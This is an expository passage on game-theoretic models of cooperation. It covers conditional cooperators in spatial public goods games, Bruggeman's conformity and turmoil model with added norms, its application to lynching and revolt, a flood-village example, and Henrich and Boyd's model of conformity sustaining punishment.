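*Conditional strategies and the evolution of cooperation in spatial public goods games* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2012) added conditional cooperators to the spatial public-goods game, played in groups of five. The most cautious type contributed only if all four other members were also willing to, and drove out the defectors even when *r* was barely above 1, far below the 3.75 or so that unconditional cooperators need. Because these cautious cooperators gave nothing to any group that contained a defector, defectors ended up surrounded by people they could not exploit.

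This protection depends on a stable arrangement of neighbours, and Szolnoki and Perc found that it disappears when everyone mixes with everyone. Cautious players must also know who is willing to contribute before they contribute themselves. They would do little to start a revolt, since a single known defector is enough to stop them from taking part.

### Rescue, revolt and lynching

In the conformity model, groups can cooperate for harmful causes as well as good ones. Bruggeman, Weenink and Mak suggest that the model they applied to street fights may also describe bystanders who help a victim together, crowds that rise against a weakened government, and lynch mobs. In each case, cooperating scores higher because the participants believe the outcome is valuable, whether or not it is. The dissatisfaction formula covers only group members, so it does not count harm to a lynching victim.

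They discuss Nussio's explanation of lynchings in Mexico, which attributes them to solidarity, peer pressure, local norms and a network through which reputations spread. They think this leaves out what sets the crowd off. In their view, the accusation itself, for example that somebody has stolen a child, agitates people, and gossip then agitates them further. Elsewhere, accusations of rape or blasphemy have had the same effect. But an accusation also gives people a target and a reason to attack. In the model's terms, it raises interest in the supposed public good, *S*₀, as well as turmoil, so a lynching that follows an accusation is weak evidence that accidents started the lynching.

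Reputation and punishment can support harmful behaviour just as well. Panchanathan and Boyd's condition includes the cost of the collective action but not its benefit. A community that shuns people for staying away can therefore sustain an activity that harms its members more than it benefits them. Slower remedies at least give people time to check whether an accusation is true, which someone who copies the nearest ten people does not have.

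### Adding a norm to the model

Groups can combine these routes. Bruggeman and colleagues write that if a norm of strength *h* adds the term −*h* Σ *S*ᵢ to the group's dissatisfaction, cooperation will emerge without the sudden jump, or phase transition, that otherwise occurs at a critical level of turmoil.

That is true only if the norm is strong enough. In the mean-field calculation, a norm has the same effect as raising *S*₀ by *h*, and the threshold without turmoil becomes (*D* − *h*)/(*C* + *D*). The table uses the usual scores of *C* = 1 and *D* = ½. (Because *H* counts each pair of people twice, an *h* added directly to it would have to be twice as large to have the effects shown.)

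| Strength of the norm, *h* | 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold without turmoil | 33% | 27% | 17% | 7% | 0% |
| Critical turmoil | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.03 | no jump |

A weak norm makes the group easier to tip into cooperation, but cooperation still rises in a jump. At a strength of 0.50, even someone who sees nobody else cooperating no longer prefers to defect. With any stronger norm, everyone cooperates even without turmoil, so turmoil can only reduce cooperation by making some people defect by accident.

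A government can use the same kind of push against a revolt by threatening protesters with punishment, which makes *h* negative and raises critical turmoil. When *h* is −0.25, the threat exactly cancels people's interest in the public good, and turmoil can no longer tip a large group into protest.

Bruggeman, Weenink and Mak mention simulations in which the push depends on the number of people who enforce the norm, and others in which people have faulty information about what others have done. Making the push depend on the number of enforcers is more realistic than fixing *h*, because a norm that nobody enforces exerts no push. It also brings back the question of why anyone would enforce the norm. Bruggeman's *A Sociology of Humankind* (2024) places computational models of cooperation in a history of 300,000 years.

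### When people begin to understand their situation

Bruggeman and colleagues expect that if a situation lasts, people will come to understand it and may start acting strategically. The group will then need norms to keep cooperation going.

In a hypothetical village, people rush out at night to pile sandbags against a flood. Nobody records who helps, and anyone who sees their neighbours carrying sandbags picks one up. By the third day, the villagers know how heavy the work is and how little difference one person makes, and some stop helping.

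Suppose that 5% of those still working stop for good each day, while the rest remain conformists with a threshold of one third. After ten days, 60% are still working, and after 21 days, 34% are. The next day the figure falls to 32%, below the threshold, and everyone else stops too. For the first three weeks, an observer might think the system was holding up reasonably well.

Everybody might instead learn gradually and give more weight to their payoffs. With *w* as that weight, the threshold in a very large group is 1/3 + *w*/2.25, as calculated earlier. Turmoil can start cooperation only if *w* is below 0.375, but once everyone is cooperating and the turmoil has ended, cooperation can last until *w* reaches 1.5. Cooperation can therefore survive much of this learning, but if it collapses, people may by then give their payoffs too much weight for turmoil to restart it.

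The argument that a group must become organised or fail applies to large groups doing demanding work for a long time. Other groups may avoid both outcomes. The flood may go down first, or few people may want to stop because the work is light or they enjoy the company. In a small group where each contribution makes a visible difference, people may feel little temptation to free ride.

Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, show how conformity could help such a group keep going. People in their model sometimes copy whoever is doing best and sometimes copy the majority. The strength of conformity relative to copying success is α, which lies between 0 and 1. Without punishment, conformity can maintain cooperation only if α is above one half. Henrich and Boyd think such strong conformity is very unlikely, because people would then never adopt anything new, however useful.

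Conformity can maintain punishment much more easily. If nearly everyone contributes and nearly everyone punishes, free riding doesn't pay, so the only people to punish are those who fail to contribute by mistake. A second-order free rider saves very little by leaving that to others, and a slight tendency to follow the majority is enough to outweigh the saving. Let *e* be the chance of a mistake, φ the cost of punishing someone and ρ the cost of being punished. Conformity needs a strength of only about

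α > *e*φ/ρ

If people make mistakes 1% of the time and punishment costs the target three times what it costs the punisher, as in Fehr and Gächter's second experiment, α needs to be only about 0.3%. If people also punish those who fail to punish, α can be even smaller, about 0.07% in a group of 20.

Punishment and conformity can also sustain cooperation together. Cooperation is stable with an α above 17% if the expected punishment equals four fifths of the cost of contributing, and with an α above 33% if it equals half. Henrich and Boyd suggest that this may be why people queue, vote and pay more tax than the fear of getting caught would explain.

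Their result concerns groups in which cooperation and punishment are already common. A group where nobody contributes or punishes is also stable, and they rely on competition between groups, or imitation of more successful neighbours, to spread cooperation and punishment. In their model, contributors sometimes defect by mistake, but defectors never contribute by mistake. They reason that a friend may forget to help on moving day, but hardly anyone starts carrying boxes by accident. Bruggeman's theory, by contrast, depends on defectors sometimes contributing by accident.

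If such accidents do happen in turmoil, the two models could describe successive stages, with turmoil getting people to contribute and punishment keeping them contributing. But turmoil would supply only contributors, not punishers. In the flooded village, people who copied their neighbours would all be carrying sandbags, but none of them would yet be in the habit of reproaching anyone who didn't help. Conformity would discourage the first person to complain, just as it discouraged the first person to pick up a sandbag. The villagers would have to start punishing, or at least recording who didn't help, while most of them were still helping.
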